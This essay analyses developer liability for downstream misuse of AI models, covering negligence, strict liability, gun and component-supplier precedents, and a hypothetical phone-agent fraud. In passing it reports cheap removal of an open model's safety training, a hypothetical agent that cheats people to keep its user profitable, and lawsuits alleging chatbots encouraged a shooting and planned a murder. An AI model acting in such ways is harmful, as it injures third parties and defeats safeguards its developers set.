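# How far AI developers should answer for foreseeable misuse by the companies that deploy their models

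## From the model developer to the victim

Developer liability for downstream misuse concerns how far a company that trains an AI model (the developer) should answer in law for harm that other people do with it. The question arises because the leading models are general-purpose, so one model can draft contracts, write software or hold a telephone conversation. The developer supplies the model to other companies, which turn it into products. Some of those companies, or their customers, will use the products to cheat or injure people. The misuse is foreseeable if a careful supplier would have expected some buyers to act this way against its wishes.

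The law has dealt with the misuse of other goods in very different ways. Ordinary tort law lets an injured person sue a careless supplier for compensation. A United States statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over shootings. Sellers of certain chemicals must find out who is buying and why. Each approach would put a different burden on AI developers, and how heavy that burden is depends on who stands between the developer and the victim.

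### The supply chain

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) draws on over 13,000 public documents to identify links among about 9,700 organisations. Chip makers, cloud companies and data suppliers are upstream of the developer, and firms that adapt models, build applications on them or simply use them are downstream. Many firms hold several positions at once. OpenAI, for example, trains models, supplies them to others and runs its own chatbot. The supply chain is therefore closer to a network than a chain, though one can usually trace the path to a single harm.

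The developer knows how it trained the model and what the model could do before anyone adapted it. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, says developers have the most insight into these matters and control how the model first reaches others. They know much less about particular uses. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) write in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers understand their models' failure modes "but do not know how those models will actually be used."

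Often a cloud company hosts the model and sells access to it, and the developer may then see none of the traffic. According to AWS's *Data retention* page, one setting on Amazon's Bedrock service stores no requests or answers and passes none to the developer. Another setting, which Amazon requires for access to certain models, lets it share that data with the developer. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page, Amazon keeps traffic for some models for up to 30 days to look for abuse but does not share it with outside developers. Contract terms therefore partly determine what a developer can see.

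Another company may fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller dataset so that it does one job better. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes this as joint production, in which the developer supplies the base model and computing power while the downstream firm brings specialised data and expertise. A firm with its own copy of the model can fine-tune it without the developer's help. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out that people can fine-tune a model without knowing how it was made, and for purposes its builders don't know about.

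The deployer comes next. This is the company that builds a product or service on someone else's model and offers or uses it. The deployer picks the purpose, decides whether to add safeguards, and chooses which customers to accept. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) places such firms at the boundary between AI systems and the public, and cites the example of Character.AI, a chat service that wraps language models in an accessible product. The deployer usually holds the customer's name and payment details. Reed and colleagues observe that it is often smaller and less technically capable than the developer.

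The user, a person or firm that uses the deployer's product, knows what they intend to do with it. The victim is last in the chain and normally has no contract with any of the companies and no way to tell whose model was used.

Reed and colleagues conclude that nobody in the chain has complete information, so placing the full burden on one party would make it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. But their main concern is autonomous systems that do something their users did not want. In a deliberate fraud, by contrast, the model may work exactly as designed. There, suppliers don't know who the customer is or what the customer wants the product for, but they can at least ask. Wang and colleagues also stress the distance between developer and harm, yet they decline to exempt developers from responsibility, because developers are few and can still control the systems they release.

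The European Union's AI Act uses the same words with different meanings. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a "provider" develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* keeps both definitions. Under them, the developer is a provider, and so, as a rule, is the company that builds a product on the model. The deployer is the business customer who uses that product. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls the three roles model provider, system provider and system deployer, and a company can move from one role to another if it changes a system enough. Reed and colleagues find the Act's vocabulary unhelpful and reserve "deployer" for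 the company that builds the product, which is the sense used here.

### Hosted access, open weights and restricted licensing

How much control a developer keeps over a model depends on how it provides access. Under hosted access, the model runs on servers the developer controls, and customers send it requests, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), the developer can then monitor use, limit its volume, detect anomalies, investigate abuse, update safeguards, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. If a cloud company hosts the model, that company holds many of these powers, and the developer has whatever powers its contract reserves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "hosted access" more narrowly, for models that people can reach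 only through a particular application or interface, and lists API access separately. For questions of liability, the two belong together because the developer can refuse further requests in both.

Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and uses to turn inputs into outputs. A developer that releases open weights lets anyone download them and run the model independently. Toh and Jain note that the developer then loses all the powers just listed over any downloaded copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot undo a release. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can take a model down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this is a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers but does not stop a motivated person who finds a copy elsewhere.

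Safeguards on a downloaded model can also be cheap to remove. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older Meta model, for under $200 of computing. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open models take substantial computing power and skill to run and modify, so the danger from those models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. These requirements offer little protection when a smaller model is enough for the misuse.

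Restricted licensing is a middle course in which the developer gives out copies but limits who may receive them or what recipients may do with them. Being able to download a model's weights doesn't mean being free to use them in any way, as *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) illustrates. Anyone can download Meta's Llama 3.1 or DeepSeek-R1, but Llama comes under Meta's own community licence, while DeepSeek-R1 comes under the MIT licence, a short standard text that permits almost anything. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) recounts that the image generator Stable Diffusion switched from a licence with use restrictions to an open-source one and back again, at a time when courts had not yet tested such restrictions.

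A developer may have a legal claim when someone breaches its licence, but it cannot shut off a model that has already been downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's models, despite an express ban, as evidence that licence terms offer little practical security once the weights are public. For frontier models that exceed safety thresholds, it suggests limiting downloads to researchers with verified credentials, so that the developer can refuse access before supplying the model.

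One model can reach deployers by more than one of these routes. Alibaba releases weights for its Qwen models and also rents Qwen through its own cloud service, so it can cut off some deployers but may not know who others are. A rule about developer responsibility therefore has to depend on how the particular deployer got the model, not on whether the model is labeled "open" or "closed".

### Who is at fault

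Misuse of a deployer's product covers three different situations. In one, the deployer itself intends the harm, as when a criminal group sets up a company, rents a model and uses it to commit fraud. The wrongdoer is the developer's customer, and the developer may be the only honest business able to notice.

In another case, the deployer is honest but careless. It sells to anyone with a payment card and ignores complaints, and some of its users do harm. A developer that checks only the deployer's identity will find a real company with a real product. To discover the problem, it would have to ask how the deployer deals with its own customers.

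Finally, a fraudster may deceive a careful deployer by answering its questions with forged documents and a plausible business plan. If the developer asked about the deployer's practices, it would again find nothing wrong, because those practices are sound. Only evidence from the calls or messages might reveal the fraud, and someone would have to be looking at it.

### The phone-agent case

In a hypothetical case, a deployer rents hosted access to a model and uses it to sell automated phone agents, programs that make and answer calls, to 5,000 firms. Twenty of the firms are fraudulent and use their agents to call people, impersonate a relative or a bank, and steal $20 million in total. The deployer has $2 million in assets. It did not check its customers, which would have cost it $400,000 a year. The developer could have required these checks but did not.

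Screening costs the deployer a fifth of everything it owns each year and excludes 0.4 per cent of its customers. That is only $80 a customer, compared with the $1 million that the average fraudster takes. If the victims recovered every dollar the deployer has, $18 million of their loss would remain.

Wang and colleagues note that fraudsters have already used this technique, impersonating real people in automated calls with cloned voices. On these facts, the deployer looks careless. If it had run the checks and the twenty customers had passed them with forged papers, it would have been careful but unlucky.

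### The legal terms

Tort law is the part of private law under which a person who has been harmed sues whoever is responsible. Its central branch is negligence. A victim of the phone fraud who sued the developer in negligence would first have to show that the developer owed a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming people in the victim's position. Without a duty the claim fails, however careless the developer was. The victim would then have to show breach, which means that the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have in its place. The $400,000 and the $20 million would both be evidence on that point.

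The breach must also have caused the loss. If the fraudsters would have used another supplier and robbed the same people anyway, the claim may well fail. The breach must be a proximate cause as well, which means it is close enough to the harm for a court to hold the developer liable. In these cases a criminal's deliberate choice comes between the breach and the loss, and much of the dispute over misuse is about whether that choice breaks the causal connection.

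Foreseeability affects duty, breach and proximate cause. Courts generally ask whether a careful person would have expected that kind of harm, not whether anyone could have predicted the particular event. Wang and colleagues call foreseeability a bedrock limit on liability and argue that many uses of a general-purpose model are hard or impossible to foresee. They compare its developers to telephone makers, who are not liable for crimes that people organise over the phone. The comparison fits models with open weights better than hosted ones, because a telephone maker has no control over a handset after selling it.

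Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove breach, and the defendant pays for harm its product or activity caused even if it took all reasonable care. In product liability, as Wang and colleagues describe it, every company in the chain of sale is liable to the injured person, and the companies settle afterwards who finally pays. The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most where a careful deployer has been fooled, because that deployer owes nothing in negligence.

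Under immunity, by contrast, a statute bars the claim, so even a careless defendant does not pay. A statute that protects suppliers from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their product is called a liability shield.

Lawsuits come after harm, though fear of them also makes companies careful in advance. The victim must find a defendant and prove a case, and receives any damages. Other rules require a company to take certain precautions beforehand, and officials can punish it for skipping them even if nobody has been harmed. Officials must decide which precautions are worth requiring before they know what will go wrong, and any fine normally goes to the state.

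### The three regimes

Ordinary tort law applies unless a statute displaces it. In a negligence claim, a victim can sue any company in the chain whose carelessness contributed to the loss. The court then decides whether that company owed a duty, whether it breached that duty, and whether its conduct was closely enough connected to the harm.

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, a 2005 United States law, shields gun makers and dealers from most civil suits over crimes that other people commit with their products. It has several exceptions. The most contested, the predicate exception, allows suits against a supplier that knowingly violated a statute on the sale or marketing of guns and so caused the harm.

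Precursor chemicals have ordinary industrial uses but can also be used to make illegal drugs or explosives. American and European rules require sellers of listed chemicals to identify buyers, record certain sales, report suspicious orders and, in some cases, refuse them. Officials enforce these end-use controls, which apply to the seller before anyone has been harmed.

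## The case for negligence liability

Under negligence liability, a developer pays only for misuse that reasonable care on its part would have prevented. The argument for this rule is that victims of a phone fraud, for example, had no chance to screen the deployer's customers, whereas the developer could have made the deployer do it. A developer that skipped a precaution worth its cost saved money at the victims' expense.

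Courts can apply negligence law to AI developers without new legislation. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly covers them under existing American law. It is much less clear how far that liability extends when a deployer or its customer causes harm deliberately, since courts have long hesitated to hold one person liable for another's crime.

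### When a court finds a duty

Many American courts consult the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It is not binding until a court adopts it. Under section 7 (reprinted in *New Duty and Causation Analysis*, an article for defence lawyers), anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care. Judges may deny or narrow this duty for a whole class of cases only in exceptional circumstances, and they must state a reason of principle or policy. Under section 37, people whose conduct creates no such risk are presumed to owe no duty of care.

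Stapleton (2009) points out that the Restatement never defines what it means to create a risk. A developer could argue that the fraudsters created the risk and that it merely failed to stop them, as a bystander might. This argument is hard to maintain under hosted access, where the model may be running on the developer's own servers throughout the fraudulent call. With open weights, the developer's last act was to publish the model, but publishing is still conduct, and a victim could argue that it created the risk.

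Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably allows someone else to behave badly. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) ask whether anyone could disagree, and give the example of Owen, who hands his car keys to Duncan knowing that Duncan is very drunk. Duncan then runs somebody down. They read sections 19, 34 and 37 together as a general liability for "negligent enabling". (Section 34 limits liability when someone else's act also caused the harm.) They think courts impose such liability only on a limited set of grounds.

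State courts also disagree about whether foreseeability belongs to duty or breach. The Restatement treats it as part of breach, which a jury normally decides. Steenson (2023) finds that some states have followed the Restatement, some still weigh foreseeability when they decide duty, and others have rejected the Restatement's approach. The Arizona Supreme Court declined to adopt the Restatement's framework in *Quiroz v. ALCOA* (2018). This matters to a developer because a judge decides duty and can end the case at the start, before the victims have seen any of the developer's internal records.

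Even the Restatement's drafters did not want juries to hear every claim of this kind. In a comment to section 19, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they observe that some people who buy cars will drive them irresponsibly and some who buy guns will misuse them, yet society has traditionally accepted the sale of both. They would find it "troublesome" if juries routinely decided whether a shop had screened its customers well enough, and they want judges to consider first whether such claims are good policy. Courts have ruled, for example, that car dealers need not find out whether their customers have valid driving licences.

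This comment makes it much harder to argue that a developer should have vetted its deployers. Selling access to a model is lawful, and nearly all the buyers are honest. However, a car dealer loses control of the car at the sale, while a developer that provides hosted access keeps supplying the deployer and can stop at any time. Under the comment, a judge decides whether there is a duty and is free to find one.

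### *Hamilton v. Beretta*

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, refused to find a duty of care in a well-known case about guns. The court recounts that relatives of people killed in handgun shootings sued 49 manufacturers in federal court in January 1995. Pfotenhauer's case summary, *Hamilton v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp*, explains their theory that careless distribution had created an illegal market that armed minors and criminals. After a four-week trial, according to Hausman, the jury found that 15 of 25 manufacturers had failed to take reasonable care. It awarded $3.95 million to one shooting victim, Stephen Fox, and $50,000 to his mother. Only three companies had to pay, each in proportion to its share of the handgun market.

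The companies appealed, and the federal appeals court asked the New York court whether gun makers owed victims a duty of care in marketing and distribution. In 2001 the New York court answered that these makers did not. A press report that a gun forum reposted as *rejoice not liable* quotes the judges' concern about "potentially limitless liability" and about the unfairness of holding people liable for what others do. The guns had passed through distributors, dealers and often several more owners, and the plaintiffs had not shown that different marketing would have kept the guns from the killers. The federal court followed this answer, and FindLaw's *Hamilton v. Accu-Tek* (2001) records its ruling that handgun makers owe crime victims no such duty under New York law. Without a duty, the jury's finding of carelessness could not make the companies liable.

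A negligence claim can be stronger when the defendant is more closely connected to the misuse. New York Appellate Digest describes *Williams v. Beemiller*, in which a shooting victim sued the maker, distributor and sellers of a gun. The appeal court explained that a duty may arise from a defendant's relationship to a third person's actions, and it let the negligence claim proceed because the victim alleged that the defendants had knowingly supplied that gun to a trafficker.

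A developer that publishes open weights is in much the same position as the makers in *Hamilton*, since copies may pass through many hands before one reaches a criminal. A developer that provides hosted access directly has a contract with the deployer, knows its name and may be able to see its traffic. Only one company then stands between the developer and the fraudster, which makes a duty easier to argue for. But a court could still say that the developer knew nothing about the twenty fraudulent firms in particular.

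The severity of the harm matters too. Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's highest court recognised that a holder of anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. He finds that courts are more willing to recognise a duty when someone steals something dangerous from the defendant and the harm is highly foreseeable and especially severe. A model that can help make a biological weapon fits that description better than one that can hold a telephone conversation.

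### When the victims have lost only money

Unlike shooting victims, the victims in the phone-agent case suffered no physical injury or property damage, which creates another obstacle to their claim. Negligence law imposes no general duty to avoid causing pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from some other injury. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which accountants carelessly prepared an audit report and a lender lost money by relying on it. The court denied recovery because the lender had no special relationship with the accountants. Under that rule, the phone-fraud victims could lose their case even if the developer had been grossly careless.

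Ramakrishnan wants courts to fill part of this gap. He argues that developers should owe a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes, including fraud, if a person did them. He mainly has in mind agents that do such things without being told to, such as one that cheats someone to keep its user's business profitable. He rejects a general duty to avoid enabling other people's fraud because it would expose a programming teacher to a lawsuit whenever a pupil turned to online crime.

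The phone agents don't fit neatly into either category. The agent tells the victim the lie, but the fraudster chose the lie and switched the agent on. A court that wanted to help the victims could draw on *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), which Ramakrishnan also cites. In that case, New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank for purely financial losses from an employee's fraud, emphasising that the bank knew or should have known of the risk he posed. A developer that had received warnings about a particular deployer would be in a somewhat similar position, although companies supervise employees far more closely than customers.

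### How much care is reasonable

If there is a duty, the next issue is whether the developer breached it. Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* reproduces section 3 of the Restatement, which lists the main factors as the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions. Judge Learned Hand had combined these in a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. A person is careless if they omit a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

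B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the relevant comparison is between a precaution's cost and the expected loss it prevents. Suppose that, before anything had gone wrong, the phone service in the hypothetical case carried a 10 per cent chance each year of a $20 million fraud, an expected loss of $2 million a year. Customer checks cost $400,000 a year, so they break even if they stop a fifth of the fraud. Reasonable care requires them if they stop half of it, which saves $1 million a year, but not if they stop only a tenth, which saves $200,000.

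The 10 per cent matters because a court must judge the decision by what the company could have known at the time. After the fraud, a loss of $20 million looks inevitable and $400,000 looks trivial. Much of the argument at trial would therefore be about how likely the fraud had seemed and how many fraudsters the checks would have caught.

The deployer would pay for these checks, while the developer would only have to require them by contract and confirm that they were done. If a court counted only the developer's expense, almost anything the developer could demand of a deployer would look cheap. The burden should include what both companies spend and what honest customers lose. If the checks drove away 50 honest firms that would each have gained $5,000 a year from the service, the burden would rise to $650,000. That is still below the $1 million saved, but by a much smaller margin.

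The formula does not require every company in the chain to repeat the same work. Once the deployer's checks have stopped half of the fraud, $1 million of expected loss remains. If the developer then spent another $400,000 screening the same 5,000 customers and caught a tenth of the remaining fraud, it would prevent only $100,000 of expected loss. Reasonable care might instead mean confirming that the deployer's checks exist and work.

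Juries rarely do this arithmetic. Ramakrishnan quotes California's standard instruction, under which jurors decide how "a reasonably careful person" would have acted in the defendant's situation. The formula is more useful to developers deciding what to require of deployers, and to judges deciding whether a claim is strong enough to go to a jury.

### The crime between the carelessness and the loss

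To prove causation, victims must ordinarily show that the missing precaution would more likely than not have prevented their loss. In the phone-agent case, the checks are worth requiring if they stop more than a fifth of the fraud. But a victim who can show only that the checks would have stopped, say, 40 per cent of it has not proved that they would probably have stopped this fraudster. If courts apply this standard strictly, a developer could skip a clearly worthwhile precaution and never pay damages.

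Courts have ways to close such gaps, as Ramakrishnan shows. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and such an accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Judges are also often lenient about causation when the carelessness is plain, but they do not have to be, so victims cannot count on it.

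Defendants often argue that a deliberate crime, such as the fraudster's, is a superseding cause, a later event that cuts off an earlier wrongdoer's liability. Section 34 of the Restatement instead limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. The Colorado Supreme Court (2024) recounts how a lower court applied this approach when a man injured during a rescue sued a cab company. The lower court said that even an intentional crime does not break the causal chain if it was foreseeable and the harm was within the scope of the foreseeable risks.

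On this approach, a developer that failed to require fraud checks cannot use the crime as a defence, because the checks are meant to prevent fraud. The result may be different if a customer with genuine documents and a sound business uses the phone agent to terrorise a former spouse. That is a foreseeable misuse of a telephone service, but it is not one of the risks that made omitting the fraud checks careless.

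### What the developer knew about its customer

The clearest route to liability for another person's wrong is negligent entrustment, which means supplying something to a person who the supplier knows, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously. In Goldberg and Zipursky's example, Owen is liable because he knew about Duncan's condition. Knowing that some drivers are drunk would not have been enough. The plaintiffs in *Hamilton* also argued negligent entrustment, but they failed because they had no evidence that the gun makers knew which distributors were supplying the illegal market.

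A report that one deployer's service is full of fraudsters therefore matters much more to a developer's liability than general knowledge that 0.4 per cent of phone-agent customers are crooks. The analogy with Owen is close if a deployer is a front for criminals and its application contained obvious warning signs. It is also reasonably close if the deployer is honest but has ignored complaints that reached the developer. Ramakrishnan makes a similar distinction in an example about a university that badly adapts a model for medical diagnosis. He doubts that any court would hold the developer liable unless the developer had some reason to suspect that the university would be careless.

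Negligent entrustment is easier to apply to hosted access because the developer can learn about a deployer after the contract begins and can still end its access. It is harder to apply to a developer that publishes weights for anyone to download, because that developer does not choose who receives them. When fraudsters deceive a careful deployer with forged documents, the developer usually has no warning signs to notice, so under negligence law the victims bear the loss unless they can recover it from the fraudsters.

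### Why negligence may suit general-purpose models

Most scholars who have proposed rules for AI would replace negligence with something stricter. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with some qualifications, because a general-purpose model can cause harm in many ways. A thief may steal weights that the developer stored carelessly. The developer may give a dangerous model to an outside tester without checking who works there, or lose control of a model that it uses only inside the company. A duty of reasonable care can cover these cases, whereas product liability applies only to sales and other commercial distribution.

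His main argument is that developers are not paid for all the benefits their models bring to other people. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and steal its contents. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the theft but would collect only part of what society gains from the honest pupils, so it would have a reason to make the model a worse teacher. Likewise, a developer liable whenever someone used information about medicine doses to harm themselves would make its model refuse too many ordinary questions. Under negligence, the developer would pay only if providing the information was unjustified.

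An old reply is that a business should close if it cannot pay for the damage it does. An English court took that view of a dangerous machine in *Powell v. Fall* (1880). Ramakrishnan answers that strict liability would also distort the decisions of developers that stay in business, such as which markets to enter and which questions their models will answer. He adds that liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market despite their great value to the public.

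The breadth of general-purpose models also makes the risk of misuse hard to insure. Unlike the developer of a system that only drives cars, the developer of a general-purpose model cannot anticipate most of the ways people might misuse it. Courts have raised a similar concern about insurance when refusing to hold component suppliers liable for other companies' finished products.

A narrower proposal would confine strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing a new pathogen. Ramakrishnan objects that courts have generally refused to apply strict liability to people who merely sell dangerous things. He also doubts that courts could sensibly distinguish the ability to attack a power grid from the ability to find flaws in complicated software, which defenders also need.

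He also makes an argument about very large harms. Suppose a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1 per cent risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1 per cent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence liability, choosing the safer release improves its chance of persuading a jury that it was careful, and so of avoiding bankruptcy.

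Ramakrishnan rejects the view, which he attributes to some people in the industry, that developers should never be liable for misuse, calling it "doctrinally and normatively indefensible". But he also says that it is unclear how much liability developers should bear, and that courts may often need to narrow the duty or dismiss claims early. In his one firm example, a developer should not escape all accountability if it failed to install readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs that a user was suicidal.

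His case for negligence therefore rests mainly on its flexibility. Judges can use that flexibility to hold a developer liable for ignoring a crooked deployer, but a judge persuaded by the comment on car and gun sellers could equally use it to dismiss almost every claim about poor vetting. Victims and developers would have to wait for a series of decisions, probably differing from state to state, to learn which approach courts would take.

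### The case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks that negligence lets developers off too easily. As Ramakrishnan presents his argument, courts in negligence cases focus on whether the defendant omitted some precaution, and seldom ask whether it should have undertaken a dangerous activity at all. If a model causes harm that current science can neither predict nor prevent, a court cannot name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Under strict liability, the court would not need to name one, and the developer would weigh the whole risk before releasing the model.

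Weil also thinks causation will be hard to prove. A victim might show that the developer should have tested its model more, but would then have to show that more testing would have prevented the injury. That may be impossible, because nobody can trace exactly how the model produced its output.

He also answers the argument about benefits. If AI development benefits people who do not pay for it, he argues, the government should support the beneficial kinds directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, and developers should still pay for all the harm.

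Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not solve the problem. Suppose each answer to a certain type of coding question earns the developer $1, gives other people $10 of benefit beyond what they pay, and leads on average to $5 of harm through misuse. Society gains $6 from each answer, but a strictly liable developer loses $4 and will make the model refuse. A large research grant does not change this, since the developer receives it whether or not the model answers. The developer would need a payment of more than $4 for each answer, and officials would have to work out similar payments for countless other types of question. If the developer is liable only for negligence, and the court agrees that answering was reasonable, the developer keeps its $1 and the model goes on answering.

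Ramakrishnan argues that Weil describes negligence too narrowly when it comes to dangerous activities. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company can be negligent for marketing a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. The British judge Lord Reid said in 1951 that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. A court could likewise find that releasing a model was itself negligent. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had defended a lawsuit by claiming that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers claim instead that they took reasonable precautions. He also relies on the leniency that courts have already shown on causation in cases such as *Zuchowicz*.

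He concedes that courts sometimes dismiss claims that an activity was negligent in itself, but he expects them to be less forgiving of dangerous AI than of driving. That expectation is in some tension with his advice that judges screen claims against developers strictly.

Weil's first argument is weaker for misuse by deployers than for unpredictable behaviour by the model. Someone who complains of fraud can name precautions the developer might have taken, such as asking how the deployer checks its customers or investigating a pattern of complaints. The case for strict liability is stronger when everyone was careful and the fraud succeeded anyway. The developer would then compensate the victims and could spread the cost across its customers, whereas under negligence the victims bear it alone. Ramakrishnan's argument about benefits is a reason to accept that result, but accepting it means that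 a few people bear losses so that many others can have more useful models.

### Doubts about tort liability

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, is wary of leaving the matter to any form of tort law. He fears that tort liability could halt the growth of the software industry. He notes that judges, juries and scholars built modern strict liability largely without legislation, and that the limits on liability have tended to erode over time. The standard of care a software developer should meet is also hard to define. He compares litigation to a casino in which a few plaintiffs win large sums.

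Ball thinks that tort law probably applies to AI already, and that hoping courts will leave developers alone is the riskiest strategy. He considers negligence liability a plausible compromise if it protects companies that follow the industry's best practices. But he is more attracted to contracts that AI systems would negotiate for each business customer. A developer might accept much of the risk for a florist and much less for a hospital. In return for taking part, it would receive a shield against tort claims.

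A reader commenting on the essay objected that the central question is what a careless developer owes to an injured outsider with whom it has no contract. The objection is strong in the phone-agent case, where the victims never dealt with the developer or the deployer. Ball suggests that the contracts could provide compensation for outsiders and that legislators could set minimum terms, but without such minimums the two companies would have little reason to be generous to strangers who could no longer sue. The reader also pointed out that litigation costs usually hurt an injured person more than they hurt a developer.

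Ball's worry about unpredictability is harder to dismiss. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts make mistakes and that careful developers will sometimes pay to settle claims they ought to win. He also warns that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks.

### The first lawsuits over violence by chatbot users

Courts have begun to receive claims that a chatbot contributed to a user's violence against someone else. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that a woman has sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the shooter was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. A claim over a deployer's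 customers would probably also depend on foreseeability and duty.

Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another suit, which alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a "personalized plan" for murdering him and escaping punishment. Ramakrishnan lists *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, a California case from December 2025. The complaint alleges that a chatbot confirmed a psychotic man's belief that his mother was conspiring to kill him, that he then killed her, and that OpenAI had cut its safety testing short. None of these allegations has been proven.

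The most developed case was *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal trial court in Florida refused to dismiss claims over a teenage user's suicide and treated the chatbot as a product. In January 2026, the parties agreed to settle that case and four related ones, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

The suits against OpenAI concern people who used its own chatbot, not deployers or their customers. OpenAI ran the product, set its safeguards and had direct access to the conversations. If the plaintiffs win, they will show that a developer can owe a duty to strangers whom its own users attack. A court would still have to decide whether that duty extends to a developer whose model is one part of another company's product.

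## When a component supplier answers for the finished product

Courts have long dealt with component suppliers, companies whose goods end up inside other companies' products, such as the makers of valves, car seats and industrial presses. In American law, a product liability rule determines when they must pay for harm that the finished product causes. A developer whose model runs inside a deployer's product is in a similar position. The rule usually protects the supplier, but in 2025 a federal court in Florida let a claim against Google go ahead over another company's chatbot.

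### The American component rule

Under section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a component supplier is liable for harm from a finished product if the component itself was defective and that defect caused the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. Otherwise, liability stays with the companies that made and sold the finished product.

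The facts of *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation*, a 2001 Tennessee Supreme Court case, show why the distinction matters. McArthur Davis lost three fingers and half a thumb in a metal press that Komatsu had supplied to a microwave-oven factory. The press had a "light curtain", an infrared beam that stops the machinery when a hand breaks it. But the layout of the production line, which another company had drawn to the factory's specifications, put a robot in the path of the beam, so the factory had to switch the curtain off. The press was safe by itself but became unsafe as part of the line. A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu. When the appeals court asked whether Tennessee recognised the component rule, the Tennessee Supreme Court adopted section 5 and noted that every court to face the question had accepted the doctrine.

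The official comments to section 5 explain that a supplier would otherwise have to scrutinise products it had no role in developing, and learn enough to second-guess the company already responsible for them. This is a serious concern for AI developers, whose deployers work in almost every trade. It is less serious when the missing precaution is a check on customers, because a developer can ask a medical company and a sales company much the same questions about whom they serve.

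Substantial participation can mean designing a part specially for the buyer's product, helping to modify the product to take the part, or playing a large role in choosing the part. Building to the buyer's specifications, providing technical service or advice, or knowing the buyer's plans is not enough by itself. The Supreme Court of Tennessee describes a case in which a worker fell into an open pit left by the installation of a furnace at a foundry. The furnace maker knew how the foundry meant to install the furnace, but it was not liable because it had not designed the installation. Knowledge counts for much less here than in negligent entrustment, where it can decide the case.

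*CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* (2025), a standard jury instruction from the Judicial Council of California, requires the injured person to prove that an exception to the component rule applies, although courts call the rule a defence. The rule protects a supplier only if its component is changed or transformed into a different end product. Some deployers add little more than a telephone line and a page of instructions to a model, so a victim could argue that the model is still essentially the product and that the rule does not protect its developer.

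### *O'Neil v. Crane*

The Supreme Court of California held in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012) that foreseeing a harm is not enough to make a supplier liable. Patrick O'Neil supervised repairs in the engine and boiler rooms of an aircraft carrier in the 1960s and died about 40 years later of a cancer caused by asbestos. His family sued the makers of the ship's valves and pumps, who had sold them at least 20 years before he came aboard. The asbestos dust came from insulation and replacement seals that other companies had made. The family argued that the valve and pump makers could foresee this because the Navy's specifications called for asbestos.

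The court assumed that they could foresee it and still rejected the claims, in both negligence and strict liability. It held that a manufacturer is not liable for harm caused by another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combination of the two. The court remarked that the family's theory would require makers of matches to warn people about dynamite.

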